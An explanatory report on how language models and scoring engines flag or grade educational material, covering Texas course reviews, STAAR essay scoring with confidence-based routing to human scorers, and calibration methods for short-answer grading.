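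The model's confidence averaged 0.62 for correct flags and 0.43 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot, so a confidence threshold would have thrown out some real faults and kept some false alarms. The whole book had only 56 flags, so an editor can read them all.

The second trial, on a 131-page history and social sciences textbook, produced 72 flags: 49 for grammar, 14 for bias or nuance, five for factual errors and four for conflicts with international scholarship. No expert validated them, so their precision is unknown. Some look easy to confirm, such as "Three Miles Island" for Three Mile Island, but an editor still needs to check even these against the printed page. The tool reported that the book misspelled the names of two Nobel laureates, Banting and Macleod, as "Bauting" and "Meheod". Those look like scanning errors, and because this trial used extracted text, they may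 be in the PDF's text but not on the page students read.

### Why the flags cannot reveal missed faults

The expert needed only the 56 flagged passages to measure precision. Recall, the share of the book's faults that the tool found, also depends on how many faults the book contains. The same 35 confirmed flags would be 70 per cent of the faults if the computer science textbook contains 50 of the kinds the tool was looking for, but 20 per cent if it contains 175. Cristescu and colleagues did not measure recall or test how many real faults the Judge discarded.

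To measure recall, someone who has not seen the flags must read the book separately. Suppose she finds 40 faults in the 283 pages, 20 of which the tool also found. If the tool also caught half of the faults she overlooked, its recall is about 50 per cent and the book contains about 70 faults (the 35 the tool found, divided by 0.5). The true recall is probably lower, because the reader and the tool both notice glaring mistakes easily and may both miss subtle ones. If the program also saved the Judge's rejections, she could see which of the 20 missed faults an agent had found but the Judge had rejected.

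A full reading takes up the time that the tool is meant to save, so a publisher would do it for a few books or chapters to learn how far to trust the tool on the rest. A later section covers smaller samples of unflagged material.

### Course reviews at Texas universities

In September 2025 a video of a Texas A&M University professor teaching about gender identity spread online. The university fired her, its president resigned, and public universities across the state began reviewing their courses. Emails and memos obtained by The Texas Tribune (2025), a nonprofit news organisation, show how two institutions used language models in these reviews.

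The Texas A&M University System, which runs 12 universities, used OpenAI's services to search syllabi and course descriptions for words that might raise concerns under its new rules on race and gender. On 25 September Korry Castillo, its chief strategy officer, tested the tool by asking how many courses at one of the universities discussed feminism. She reworded the question several times and got a different number each time. A colleague warned her of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that training could reduce but probably not remove.

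The Tribune doesn't report the numbers or the wordings, so the test is hard to interpret. Castillo wondered whether the tool was learning from her earlier questions or whether she needed to phrase them better. The model's ordinary randomness could also have changed the count, which she could have checked by repeating one question word for word in fresh sessions. Not every difference would be a mistake, since more courses mention feminism than study it. A more dependable method would ask the same question about each syllabus separately and save each verdict with the passage it was based on, so that staff could check the list course by course.

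System officials did not give the Tribune their search terms. A spokesperson said they were still testing the tool, with humans reviewing its results, and that "people, not software" would make any decisions about courses.

In January, Texas A&M University (2026), the system's main campus, announced the results of its own review of about 5,400 syllabi. Faculty and department heads changed hundreds of them. Deans sent 54 courses to the president and provost for possible exceptions, and the president granted 48 exceptions. The university cancelled six courses. The announcement does not mention AI, so none of these outcomes can be attributed to the tool.

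At Texas State University, the confirmed use of AI came after administrators had chosen 280 courses for review. According to the university's *Institutional Curricular Review Process* (2025), 110 were chosen because they belonged to the general education curriculum, 107 through a "content analysis" of each college's courses, and 63 because they were active but missing from the spring timetable. The document does not say whether software did the analysis, and a spokesperson declined to tell the Tribune how the university had first flagged courses. Administrators then gave faculty a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant, which was to find language that signalled advocacy or ideological commitments and write three alternatives without it. Teams that included subject experts reviewed each course before it went to the department chair, the dean and the provost's office.

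In April 2026, Chancellor Brandon Creighton said that the Texas Tech University System had "built an AI algorithm" to review material from roughly 14,000 courses, according to the San Antonio television station KSAT (2026). But *Course Content Compliance*, a notice to staff from the university's provost, says that the system's five institutions identified the courses of concern and does not mention an algorithm (Hendrick, 2026). Faculty had also been submitting their own material for review since December. It is therefore unclear how many courses the model flagged.

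The institutions identified 1,403 courses. Hendrick reports that 92 went to a committee of the system's regents, whom the governor appoints. The committee recommended changes to fewer than 60, about 4 per cent of the courses identified. According to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Tech University System to close all programs 'centered on' Sexual Orientation* (2026), almost 300 other courses changed before the committee saw them, more than 300 qualified for exemptions, and more than 680 were "not applicable" or otherwise modified. The 4 per cent figure does not measure the precision of the search, because nobody decides whether a flag was right when a professor removes a reading to avoid trouble.

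Alan Barenberg, a history professor, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that officials gave his department feedback on its courses and said an AI tool had generated it. The tool had flagged readings in his graduate seminar, including a week on how historians have studied gender and sexuality. Barenberg said the feedback misdescribed at least one reading and included instructions meant for another course. After he complained, he received a corrected form that still told him to drop the readings, and he learned that he could not appeal. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, an obvious mistake got through any checks made before the form reached him.

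### The case for the reviews and the case against

Texas A&M officials said the audit would make sure courses matched their catalogue descriptions, so that students knew what they were signing up for. That is a reasonable job for a model, and it resembles matching an item to its skill statement. Texas A&M University System's *Regents Strengthen Transparency and Accountability Across the Texas A&M System* also promised "consistent, evidence-based criteria" for every undergraduate course. The criteria are the established knowledge of the field, student demand, employers' needs, and resources and results. They do not include whether a course advocates a view, though the regents also adopted a rule on that.

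Creighton presents Texas Tech's review as a way to comply with the law and give students degrees that lead to well-paid jobs. His spokesperson pointed to how few courses the committee wanted to change.

The faculty's figures cover a different stage. In the Texas Tech Faculty Senate's *Faculty Senate Response Committee Survey Results* (2026), 150 professors at the main campus reported effects on 277 courses. About half of those who answered the question said they had changed their teaching material on their own initiative. The 367 respondents chose to take part, and unhappy professors may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for the whole faculty. But the survey records changes that the committee's count leaves out.

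Critics of the A&M tool also questioned the technology. Emily Bender, a linguist, told the Tribune that such systems only predict the next word, without reasoning or looking at information. This objection to the audit is too sweeping, because a model that receives a syllabus can find the week on feminism and quote it. T. Philip Nichols, who studies technology in education, raised the more serious objection that a syllabus may not show how an instructor treats a topic, though a human who read only the syllabus would have the same difficulty. Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M, was more open to using some such tool, but said that the university, which had not consulted its own AI council, had to prepare first.

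### Whether an expert can settle a contested criterion

An editor can check whether "Three Miles Island" is correct by looking up the name. If two editors disagree, they can settle it by consulting the same source.

A rule against advocacy gives them no such source. Texas State's administrators suggested renaming "Combating Racism in Healthcare" as "Race and Public Health in America". A specialist in public health could answer that the old title is more accurate because the course teaches methods for reducing racism. Few people would object to a course called "Combating Malaria", which uses the same verb, so the reviewer is judging whether the aim is controversial. Knowledge of public health does not help her decide how controversial an aim has to be before the rule applies.

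Texas Tech defined advocacy in a December 2025 memo from Creighton, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, as presenting certain beliefs as correct or required and pressing students to affirm them, rather than analysing them as one viewpoint among others. The memo did not explain how to tell advocacy from analysis. When faculty asked, an associate dean replied that administrators had no guidance beyond the memo and suggested "professional judgment".

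With a rule this loose, many cases never reach the final reviewer. One professor dropped a book on the history of trans people, assuming the regents would refuse it. Will Crescioni, a psychology lecturer, asked for a review of his whole course. When he would not postpone the disputed content, his department chair cancelled the course without sending it to the dean, the provost or the regents.

A second memo, in April 2026, more precisely distinguished material "centered on" sexual orientation or gender identity from material that "includes" it as background. Two reviewers would probably agree more often on whether a textbook includes a topic than on whether it advocates a view. But the memo generally barred both kinds of material from core and lower-level courses, so its clearer rule covered much more material than the first memo's. A historian who thinks the rule itself is wrong would still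 object to it, even if reviewers applied it consistently.

Faculty groups sued Texas Tech in July 2026, claiming that officials applied the exceptions inconsistently (Priest, 2026, *Texas Tech sued over limits on race, gender instruction*). One professor allegedly heard that a Holocaust course would lose its place in the core curriculum if it covered the Nazis' gay and bisexual victims. The plaintiffs in a second lawsuit, against the Texas A&M regents, argue that the regents' rule is too vague for professors to know what they may teach (Priest, 2026, *Texas A&M sued over teaching limits on race, gender*).

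The universities also differed over who should judge. Texas State began with faculty who knew the subject. At Texas Tech the regents had the final say, and some survey respondents objected that the main decision-makers lacked expertise in the subjects under review. A professor knows her readings best, but she has an interest in keeping her course. A specialist from another university could report what a reading argues, whether the field treats it as standard and whether the assignments leave students free to disagree. The people who wrote the rule should decide whether it forbids the reading.

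Before using a model to apply such a rule, a university could have several reviewers judge the same 50 courses blind, working independently as in Burleigh's design. If they often disagreed, the rule would need worked examples of what it allows and forbids. If they agreed, the university would know that people can apply the rule consistently, though the reviewers might agree only because it chose people who think alike.

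## State tests: how responses are chosen for human scoring

Texas's school tests are much better documented than its course reviews, for which no published figures show how often the software was right. In spring 2024, students in grades 3 to 10 wrote 9,690,388 answers for the reading and writing part of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). An automated engine scored all of them, and for 28.2 per cent the final score was a human's. The Texas Education Agency published how many answers reached humans by each route and how often the human and engine scores matched.

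Texas adopted this system after a redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written questions. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, the Texas Tribune (2024) reported. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reported that the number of scorers fell by almost 10,000 from about 15,000, saving about $9.8 million. The agency supplied both sets of figures, so they probably count different things.

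### How the engine scores an answer

The testing company Cambium Assessment built the engine, a classifier that learns from human-scored examples to sort each answer into one of a few categories, which here are the possible scores. It uses measures of spelling, grammar, sentence variety, paragraphing and meaning.

The agency told the Austin Chronicle that the engine is "not 'AI' such as ChatGPT". Walter Stroup, an education professor, replied that training a program on old essays and having it rate new ones is still machine learning. According to *Sue Lottridge*, ASU+GSV Summit's profile of the head of Cambium's machine-learning team, all the team's language software draws on large language models. These accounts are compatible, because a developer can use a language model to turn an answer into numbers and then train a classifier on those numbers that still returns only a score and a few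 related values.

Each test has two short questions and an essay. One short question is worth one point and asks the student to rewrite one or more sentences for clarity. The other is worth two points and asks about a reading passage. Two people score each essay, and each gives 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions, such as spelling and grammar. The agency adds their scores, so the reported scales run from 0 to 6 for ideas and 0 to 4 for conventions.

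The engine imitates this procedure with two models, one trained on the first scorer's scores and one on the second's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score. Suppose they return these probabilities for an essay's conventions:

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The engine multiplies the probabilities for each pair of scores and adds up the pairs that give the same total. A total of 2 can come from 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, so its probability is 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.37. A total of 3 can come from 1 + 2 or 2 + 1, so its probability is 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.39. The engine reports a 3 because it is the most likely total, even though each model's most likely score was 1, which would give a total of 2. A human scorer could easily differ from the engine on an essay like this.

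Cambium trained the engine twice, first on data from earlier trials of the questions. For all eight essays, those trials took place in 2022. A few days after testing closed in April 2024, the company retrained the engine on human scores from the live test and rescored every answer. The retrained version supplied the final scores wherever no human did.

### How the engine's confidence is calculated

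Cambium fits the statistical model behind the confidence score on answers that it held back from the engine's training, recording a 1 where the engine's score matches the final human score and a 0 where it doesn't. The method is probit regression:

P(match) = Φ(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

The *x* values describe the engine's output, and fitting sets *a* and the *b* values. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

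The agency does not list the *x* values. Suppose the only one is the gap between the two most probable scores, and the fitted values are *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 2. The essay above has a gap of 0.39 − 0.37 = 0.02, so its confidence is Φ(0.24) = 0.59. An essay with a gap of 0.70 would get Φ(1.6) = 0.95. *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (Texas Education Agency, 2023) similarly reports that low-confidence answers often lie on the border between two scores.

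The confidence model predicts whether the engine and a human scorer would agree, not whether the score is correct. If scorers regularly undervalue an unusual but effective style, the engine will learn to undervalue it too. The confidence model will then correctly predict agreement, so it will not send the answer to a human.

For essays, Cambium calculates confidence separately for the ideas score and the conventions score, puts the two values on a common scale and adds them. High confidence in the ideas score can therefore offset low confidence in the conventions score, and the essay may not be sent for human review even though one score is doubtful.

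Finally, Cambium converts confidence into percentiles using the same held-back answers. The tenth percentile is the confidence value that a tenth of those answers fell below.

### Three routes to a human scorer

The counts below combine the two versions of the engine. Each answer appears under one route only.

| Route | Short answers | Essays | All | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 634,980 | 291,526 | 926,506 | 9.6% |
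| Unusual answer or score | 103,508 | 118,963 | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 | 531,613 | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total scored by humans | 1,795,422 | 942,102 | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |
| Scored by the engine alone | 4,672,391 | 2,280,473 | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

The random sample serves as the audit sample and supplies the human scores for retraining the engine. It is large enough to check the engine separately for different groups of students. On one-point questions, the engine matched the human score on 95.4 to 95.8 per cent of answers in each of the seven groups the agency examined, which included Black students, Latino students, white students and English learners. On one two-point question, the engine missed the agency's targets for boys and for English learners.

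The second route sends all its answers to expert scorers. It covers answers with unfamiliar vocabulary, very short essays that scored above the minimum, and essays that the engine's two models scored more than one point apart. It also covers a few answers that resemble ones human scorers had marked as impossible to score.

More than half of the answers scored by humans were sent to them because of low confidence. The agency had planned to send about 25 per cent of all answers to humans. It sent more because each version of the engine flagged the tenth of answers it scored with the least confidence. If both had flagged the same answers, about 10 per cent would have gone to humans for low confidence. The agency is considering using only the retrained version for routing, because some answers went to humans even though that version, which produced the final scores, had scored them with adequate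 confidence.

The scorers never see the engine's score, so their scores are independent of it. If they saw it and tended to go along with it, the agreement figures would be inflated, and the engine would be retrained partly on its own earlier output.

Most short answers on the random and low-confidence routes get one human reader. A quarter get a second, and an expert settles any difference between the two scores. Every essay gets two readers, and an expert steps in if their scores are more than one point apart.

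### Answers that get zero without a human check

Before any routing, the engine gives a zero to answers that are blank, refuse the task ("I don't know"), are mostly in Spanish, are too short, repeat the same text or mostly copy the test. An essay is too short if it has fewer than nine words. It counts as copied if 80 per cent of it exactly matches the passage, question or directions.

No human sees these answers. The agency based the rules on evidence about the engine's performance and on its judgement that such answers cannot meet the rubric's minimum. Human scorers have similar categories, including one for insufficient responses, so they would almost certainly also give a six-word essay a zero. The Texas Education Agency nevertheless stated publicly in 2023 that answers with these codes go to human scorers. In spring 2024, only answers with three of the nine codes did.

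About 2 per cent of short answers and 10 per cent of essays got an automatic zero, more than 400,000 responses in all. In grade 3, about one essay in six got one.

The rule on copying is the hardest to defend. A 400-word essay that is 80 per cent quotation still has 80 words of the student's own, but the closest category for human scorers covers answers with no original writing. The random sample is a tenth of the essays that remained after the automatic zeros, or 9 per cent of all essays, so it can't show how often the two rules lead to different scores. Experts could find out by reading a few hundred of the copied essays each year.

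### How often the engine and humans agreed

The table gives exact agreement on short answers, averaged over the eight questions of each kind.

| Questions | Random sample: two humans | Random sample: engine and human | Low confidence: two humans | Low confidence: engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Two-point | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| All 16 | 84.8% | 87.1% | 78.9% | 72.5% |

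In the random sample, the engine agreed with the human score more often than two humans agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because its score is compared with the final human score, which an expert decided wherever two readers differed, while the readers' agreement with each other is based on their original scores. About a fifth of the short answers in the random sample had also been used to train the engine. Agreement was no lower on answers held back from training (87.8 per cent), but two human scorers had agreed on most of these, so they were probably easier than average.

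The confidence score separated easier answers from harder ones. The engine and the human gave different scores to 12.9 per cent of the short answers in the random sample and to 27.5 per cent of those with low confidence. Still, the human gave nearly three quarters of the low-confidence short answers the same score as the engine.

The agency does not report agreement for accepted decisions, but its figures allow an estimate. The random sample includes confident and doubtful answers in their natural proportions. Outside that sample, about 19 per cent of the short answers that the engine could score had low confidence. If *x* is the agreement on the remaining 81 per cent, then

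0.19 × 72.5 + 0.81 × *x* = 87.1

and *x* is about 90.5 per cent. A human would therefore have given a different score to roughly one in ten of the short answers that the engine scored alone, or more than 400,000 answers. They are not all missed errors. The same calculation for pairs of humans gives 86 per cent, so a second human would have disagreed with the first even more often.

### What one human score is worth

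The agency correctly concludes from the low agreement that its threshold picks out answers that are difficult to score, but humans found them difficult too. One person's score on a low-confidence answer becomes final, and another scorer would often have given a different one.

The one-point questions show how much this matters. Suppose every answer has one right score, each human gives it with probability *p*, and different scorers make their mistakes independently. Two humans agree when both are right or both are wrong, so on low-confidence answers

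*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.885

which makes *p* about 0.94. If the engine is right with probability *q*, its agreement with a human is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.847

and *q* is about 0.90. For every 100 of these answers, the human changes about 15 of the engine's scores. About ten of those changes replace a wrong score with the right one, and about five replace the right score with a wrong one. The net gain is four or five right scores per 100 readings.

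This calculation probably flatters the human scorers, because two who misread the rubric in the same way also agree.

Three quarters of the low-confidence short answers, about 793,000, had only one reader. If readers would disagree on these as often as they did on the double-scored answers, a different reader would have given roughly 170,000 of them a different score. Texas also gives second readings to a quarter of the short answers in the random sample. It could give more second readings to low-confidence answers, where readers disagree more often, and keep enough in the random sample to measure ordinary human agreement.

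Human agreement fell further on essays. Two scorers gave the same rubric score to 67 per cent of essays in the random sample and 55 per cent of the low-confidence essays. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) fell from 0.74 to 0.47.

The mix of scores explains part of this fall. In grade 4 conventions, human QWK was 0.67 in the random sample, where each scorer's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80, and 0.33 among low-confidence essays, where the standard deviation was 0.66. When two scorers have the same average, QWK is 1 minus the mean squared difference between their scores divided by the sum of their variances. The mean squared difference in the random sample was therefore 0.33 × (0.64 + 0.64) = 0.42. If it had been the same among low-confidence essays, their QWK would have been about 1 − 0.42/0.87 = 0.52. The narrower spread of scores thus accounts for the drop from 0.67 to 0.52, nearly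 half of the total fall, and larger disagreements account for the rest.

The averages show a clear benefit from human scoring of low-confidence essays, even though the engine's second model matched a human scorer on 55 per cent of them, as often as two humans matched each other. For conventions in grade 9, humans gave these essays an average of 2.27 out of 4, while the engine gave 1.83. For ideas in grade 4, the engine's average was too high by a similar amount, at 2.52 out of 6 compared with 2.09 from humans. Individual scorers differ from one another in both directions, while an engine that consistently scores too low or too high shifts the results of a whole grade.

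Other studies give mixed evidence on whether machines and people have trouble scoring the same answers. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compared four kinds of model on essays from a French language examination. Human raters agreed with each other 78 per cent of the time on essays that all four models scored correctly, and 63 per cent of the time on essays that all four got wrong. But in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), which used about 800 students' answers to two biology questions, models did worst on answers of middling quality, while a second human expert did not. The biology experts used an analytic rubric, which awards points for separate parts of an explanation. That may have given them less room to disagree than the Texas essay scorers, who judge ideas as a whole. Where experts can apply the rubric consistently, an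 answer that the model scores with low confidence is well worth sending to one.

### The flag for unfamiliar vocabulary

The retrained engine flagged about 65,000 answers for unfamiliar vocabulary. The experts scored 97 to 100 per cent of them zero, depending on the question. Scoring them all zero automatically would have produced almost the same results, and the agency is considering doing so.

The exceptions were mostly in grade 3, where about 56 of the 1,868 flagged essays (3 per cent) earned at least one point for ideas. The engine may have failed to recognise these essays because of their spelling. If Texas makes these zeros automatic, it could exempt grade 3 and keep sending experts a small random share of the flagged essays from other grades to check whether the pattern changes.

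The flag for unusual essay scores was far more useful, because no single automatic score would have suited all the flagged essays. In grade 6, experts gave 48 per cent of them a zero for ideas and 7 per cent the full six points.

### Changes since 2024

As of July 2026, the spring 2024 study was the latest on automated scoring in the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest*, its collection of technical reports. The agency told the Austin Chronicle that it still compares engine and human scores throughout the testing period. If the engine stops matching human scorers well enough, the agency pauses scoring, has the engine retrained and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews, who studies education policy at the University of Texas, worries that such monitoring weakens over time because "people stop checking". New results for each route would help to address his concern.

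Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has also automatically rescored essays by students within one point of the next performance level, according to its *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*. A new program will replace STAAR from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

### Flagging a fixed share of each batch

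The percentiles behind the Texas threshold come from answers that Cambium held back when it trained the engine. In practice, the threshold is therefore a fixed confidence value, and the share of live answers below it can rise or fall. In grade 7, 24.3 per cent of essays went to humans because the engine's confidence was low. If the engine's two versions had each flagged exactly a tenth of essays, they would have flagged at most 20 per cent between them, so at least one must have flagged more than 12 per cent.

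Measurement Incorporated, another testing company, sends a fixed share of answers to human scorers. Answers arrive over several weeks as schools finish their tests, and the company scores them in batches, selecting the roughly 10 per cent of each batch with the lowest confidence for human review. A batch of 5,000 answers produces about 500 reviews however difficult the answers are, so the company knows how many scorers it needs and can return results promptly. To find the exact tenth of all answers with the lowest confidence, it would have to wait for the last batch.

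In October 2025 the company reported a comparison of the two methods on ten questions from grades 3 to 8, each with more than 70,000 real answers. It compared the answers flagged batch by batch with those below a single threshold for the whole set. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.901 to 0.979.

These figures are high, but the batch method still left some doubtful answers without review. For the question with the lowest kappa, each method flagged about 6,800 answers, and the batch method missed about 600 of the answers below the overall threshold. Over all ten questions, it missed about 3,200 such answers, or 4 per cent of those below the overall threshold, and sent scorers an equal number of less doubtful answers instead.

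The company also ran McNemar's test, which found no significant difference between the methods for any question. That result is uninformative because the test compares the number of answers that only one method flagged with the number that only the other flagged. Both methods flagged practically the same total, so those two numbers had to be practically equal, even if the methods had chosen entirely different answers.

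The close match depends on the batches being similar. Suppose 10,000 answers arrive in ten batches of 1,000, and the last batch comes from schools with many students who are new to English. The engine has processed few answers like theirs, so it scores many in this batch with low confidence.

| | Nine ordinary batches | One hard batch | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
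| Answers below the overall threshold | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Reviews with the overall threshold | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Reviews with a tenth of each batch | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both methods need 1,000 reviews, but the batch method leaves 180 doubtful answers in the hard batch unreviewed and instead selects 180 answers from the ordinary batches that the engine scored more confidently. If the engine is wrong on 40 per cent of answers below the overall threshold and 5 per cent of those above it, 72 of the unreviewed answers keep a wrong score, while the extra reviews in the ordinary batches catch only nine errors. Kappa between the two methods' selections would still be 0.80, which many researchers would call substantial agreement, although all 72 wrong scores fall on students from the same few schools.

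Measurement Incorporated did not report results for separate batches or check whether the flagged answers had wrong scores, so its figures cannot rule out a case like this. A program could protect against it by reviewing the lowest tenth of every batch and also every answer below a fixed confidence value. In the example, that would raise the hard batch's reviews from 100 to 280. The program would need extra scorers only for batches where more than a tenth of the answers fell below the fixed value.

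### Ohio and New Jersey

Ohio also uses a Cambium engine. Its published procedure mainly checks the engine as a whole and has no separate route for doubtful answers. According to the Ohio Department of Education's *Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process*, last updated in January 2026, two people score 2,500 sample answers to a new question, and a third settles every disagreement. Cambium trains the engine on 2,000 of these answers and tests it on the other 500. During live testing, humans also score the first 500 answers and 25 per cent of the rest.

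Checking the first 500 answers can expose a badly malfunctioning engine before it has scored many students' work. If engine and humans agree on 90 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But the first answers come from whichever schools test earliest, so good agreement on them does not guarantee good agreement later. The continuing 25 per cent check can detect a later drop. If Ohio picks those answers without regard to the engine's confidence, it learns more than Texas about how well the engine scores ordinary answers, but catches fewer individual errors for the same amount of reading.

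New Jersey planned a system closer to the Texas one for the new state tests it introduced in spring 2026. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that Cambium's proposal assumed 25 per cent of answers would go to human scorers supplied and trained by Measurement Incorporated. A state spokesperson said the system would flag "unusual" or "borderline" answers for human review.

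The union and parent advocates who objected to this plan wanted less machine scoring, but the previous test had used more of it. The year before, an engine alone had scored about 90 per cent of essays. Around 2016, a human and a machine both scored every piece of writing, and a second human read it if the two scores were far apart.

Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, proposed that a person also reread the writing of any student who failed the machine-scored sections. That would protect students from failing because the engine scored them too low, even when it gave those scores high confidence. It would not find students who passed because the engine scored them too high.

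## Grading short answers with a confidence threshold

A university teacher has far fewer human-scored answers than the developers of the Texas engine had, so she is more likely to use a general language model, perhaps one trained further on her past exams. She can still accept the grades it gives with high confidence and check the rest herself.

### Choosing the threshold on answers already graded

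Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, described a scheme that later systems resemble. Human graders first score some answers. Developers train the model on most of these and keep the rest, the development set, to choose a confidence threshold. The people running the test decide how much error they can accept. The developers then pick the threshold that lets the model grade as many development answers as possible within that limit, and apply it to new answers. The model was a classifier built on BERT, an early language model that cannot follow a grading prompt.

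The limit applies to all the final grades, including those from human graders, whom the scheme assumes to be perfect, so the model's own grades can have a larger error than the limit. Funayama and colleagues measured error by squaring the gap between each final grade and the correct one, averaging the squares and taking the square root. With 100 answers and a limit of 0.2, the squared gaps can add up to 4, which allows four one-point errors. Four errors are 5 per cent of the model's grades if it grades 80 of the answers, but 20 per cent if it grades only 20. A school that wants the grades it accepts from the model to be reliable should set the limit on those grades alone.

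In tests on 10 questions in English and 17 in Japanese, the overall error was close to the chosen limit in most settings. Coverage depended on how well human graders agreed. At the strictest limit, it was twice as high for questions with above-average agreement as for the others. Mistakes in the human scores may be part of the reason. If a grader gave a development answer the wrong score, a model that confidently gives the right score counts as wrong, and the threshold rises to exclude such cases. Funayama and colleagues expect a human grader to recheck the development answers on which the model seems confident but wrong.

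Even with perfect human scores, a threshold that works on the development set may let through more errors later. Alves and Vermeersch, who also chose theirs on a sample, note that this does not guarantee a limit on errors. Risk-control methods can guarantee one, but they need enough graded answers. Suppose a teacher wants to be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 5 per cent of accepted grades are wrong. If she has fixed one threshold in advance, she must check 59 accepted grades and find no errors, or 93 and find at most one. If she tries several thresholds and keeps the best, she needs to check more, because one of them may pass by luck. The guarantee also assumes that future answers resemble the ones she checked.

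*Beyond the Score* (2025) applies a related method, conformal prediction, to essays. The method produces a set of possible scores for each essay, designed so that at least 90 per cent of the sets contain the correct score. A testing program could accept an essay's score when the set contains only one and send the essay to an expert otherwise. However, the 90 per cent applies to all the essays together, so the error rate among accepted scores can be higher than 10 per cent. Suppose 10 sets out of 100 miss the correct score. If 40 of the 100 sets contain a single score and eight of those scores are wrong, 20 per cent of the accepted scores are wrong.

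### Three ways to get a confidence score

Suppose a question asks why the handle of a metal spoon gets hot when the other end is in soup. The rubric gives a point for saying that heat travels through the metal. A student writes "the heat goes up the spoon", and a language model gives the answer the point.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 along with each yes-or-no verdict, then subtracted 1 and divided by 9, so a reply of 9 becomes 0.89.

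Developers can also calculate the model's confidence from its probabilities, if the supplier makes them available. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If it assigns 0.70 to "yes", 0.15 to "Yes" and 0.12 to "no" when it is about to give its verdict, its confidence in a yes is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85.

When the model grades the same answer several times, the confidence is the share of runs that give the most common verdict, so four yeses out of five give a confidence of 0.8. Five runs cost five times as much as one.

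### Comparing the three methods

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared these methods on seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. They used three collections of graded answers: long answers to four chemistry questions (RiceChem), short answers to school science questions (SciEntsBank), and short answers about electrical circuits (Beetle).

The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). Verdicts with similar confidence are grouped together, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0. If 60 verdicts have a confidence of 0.95 and 80 per cent are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.65 and 60 per cent are right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

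Asking the model for its confidence gave the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated runs and 0.235 for token probabilities. It also gave the lowest ECE for both small and large models on each of the three collections. GPT-OSS-120B was the best single model, with an average ECE of 0.100 when asked for its confidence.

For routing, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their calibration, so the table also gives two other measures from the study, averaged over the four large models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when the scores carry no information about which verdicts are right, and 1 when every right verdict scores higher than every wrong one. The last column gives the largest share of verdicts that a school could accept with no more than 10 per cent of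 the accepted verdicts being wrong.

| Answers | Source of confidence | ECE | AUC | Coverage at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Asking | 0.150 | 0.612 | 4% |
| RiceChem | Token probability | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0% |
| RiceChem | Repeated runs | 0.218 | 0.563 | 0% |
| SciEntsBank | Asking | 0.121 | 0.639 | 31% |
| SciEntsBank | Token probability | 0.215 | 0.657 | 20% |
| SciEntsBank | Repeated runs | 0.198 | 0.550 | 0.4% |
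| Beetle | Asking | 0.156 | 0.635 | 17% |
| Beetle | Token probability | 0.262 | 0.618 | 1% |
| Beetle | Repeated runs | 0.249 | 0.539 | 0.1% |

Token probabilities had the worst calibration on all three collections but the best AUC on two. Asking the model for its confidence still gave the highest coverage on all three, so it was better at picking out a group of verdicts that were nearly all right. None of the methods separated right verdicts from wrong ones well. With errors limited to 5 per cent, the highest coverage for any model on any collection was 19.5 per cent.

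Repeated runs did badly because they rarely disagreed. Across the study, all five runs gave the same verdict in 89.5 per cent of cases. These verdicts all had a confidence of 1, so a threshold could only accept all of them or none. Since the large models were right only 73 to 78 per cent of the time overall, accepting nearly nine tenths of their verdicts could not bring errors down to 10 per cent.

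### Temperature scaling

A developer can use some graded answers to correct confidence scores that are consistently too high or too low. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a correction with a single number, which they called temperature scaling, usually worked as well as more complicated ones.

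Before a model produces probabilities, it has a raw score *z* for each possible grade. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a number *T* before converting them:

P(grade *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The sum runs over all the possible grades. Suppose the raw scores for grades 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2 and 4. With *T* = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the probability of grade 2 is 54.6 / (2.7 + 7.4 + 54.6) = 0.84. With *T* = 2, it is 7.4 / (1.6 + 2.7 + 7.4) = 0.63. With *T* = 0.5, it is 0.98. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the most probable grade stays the same.

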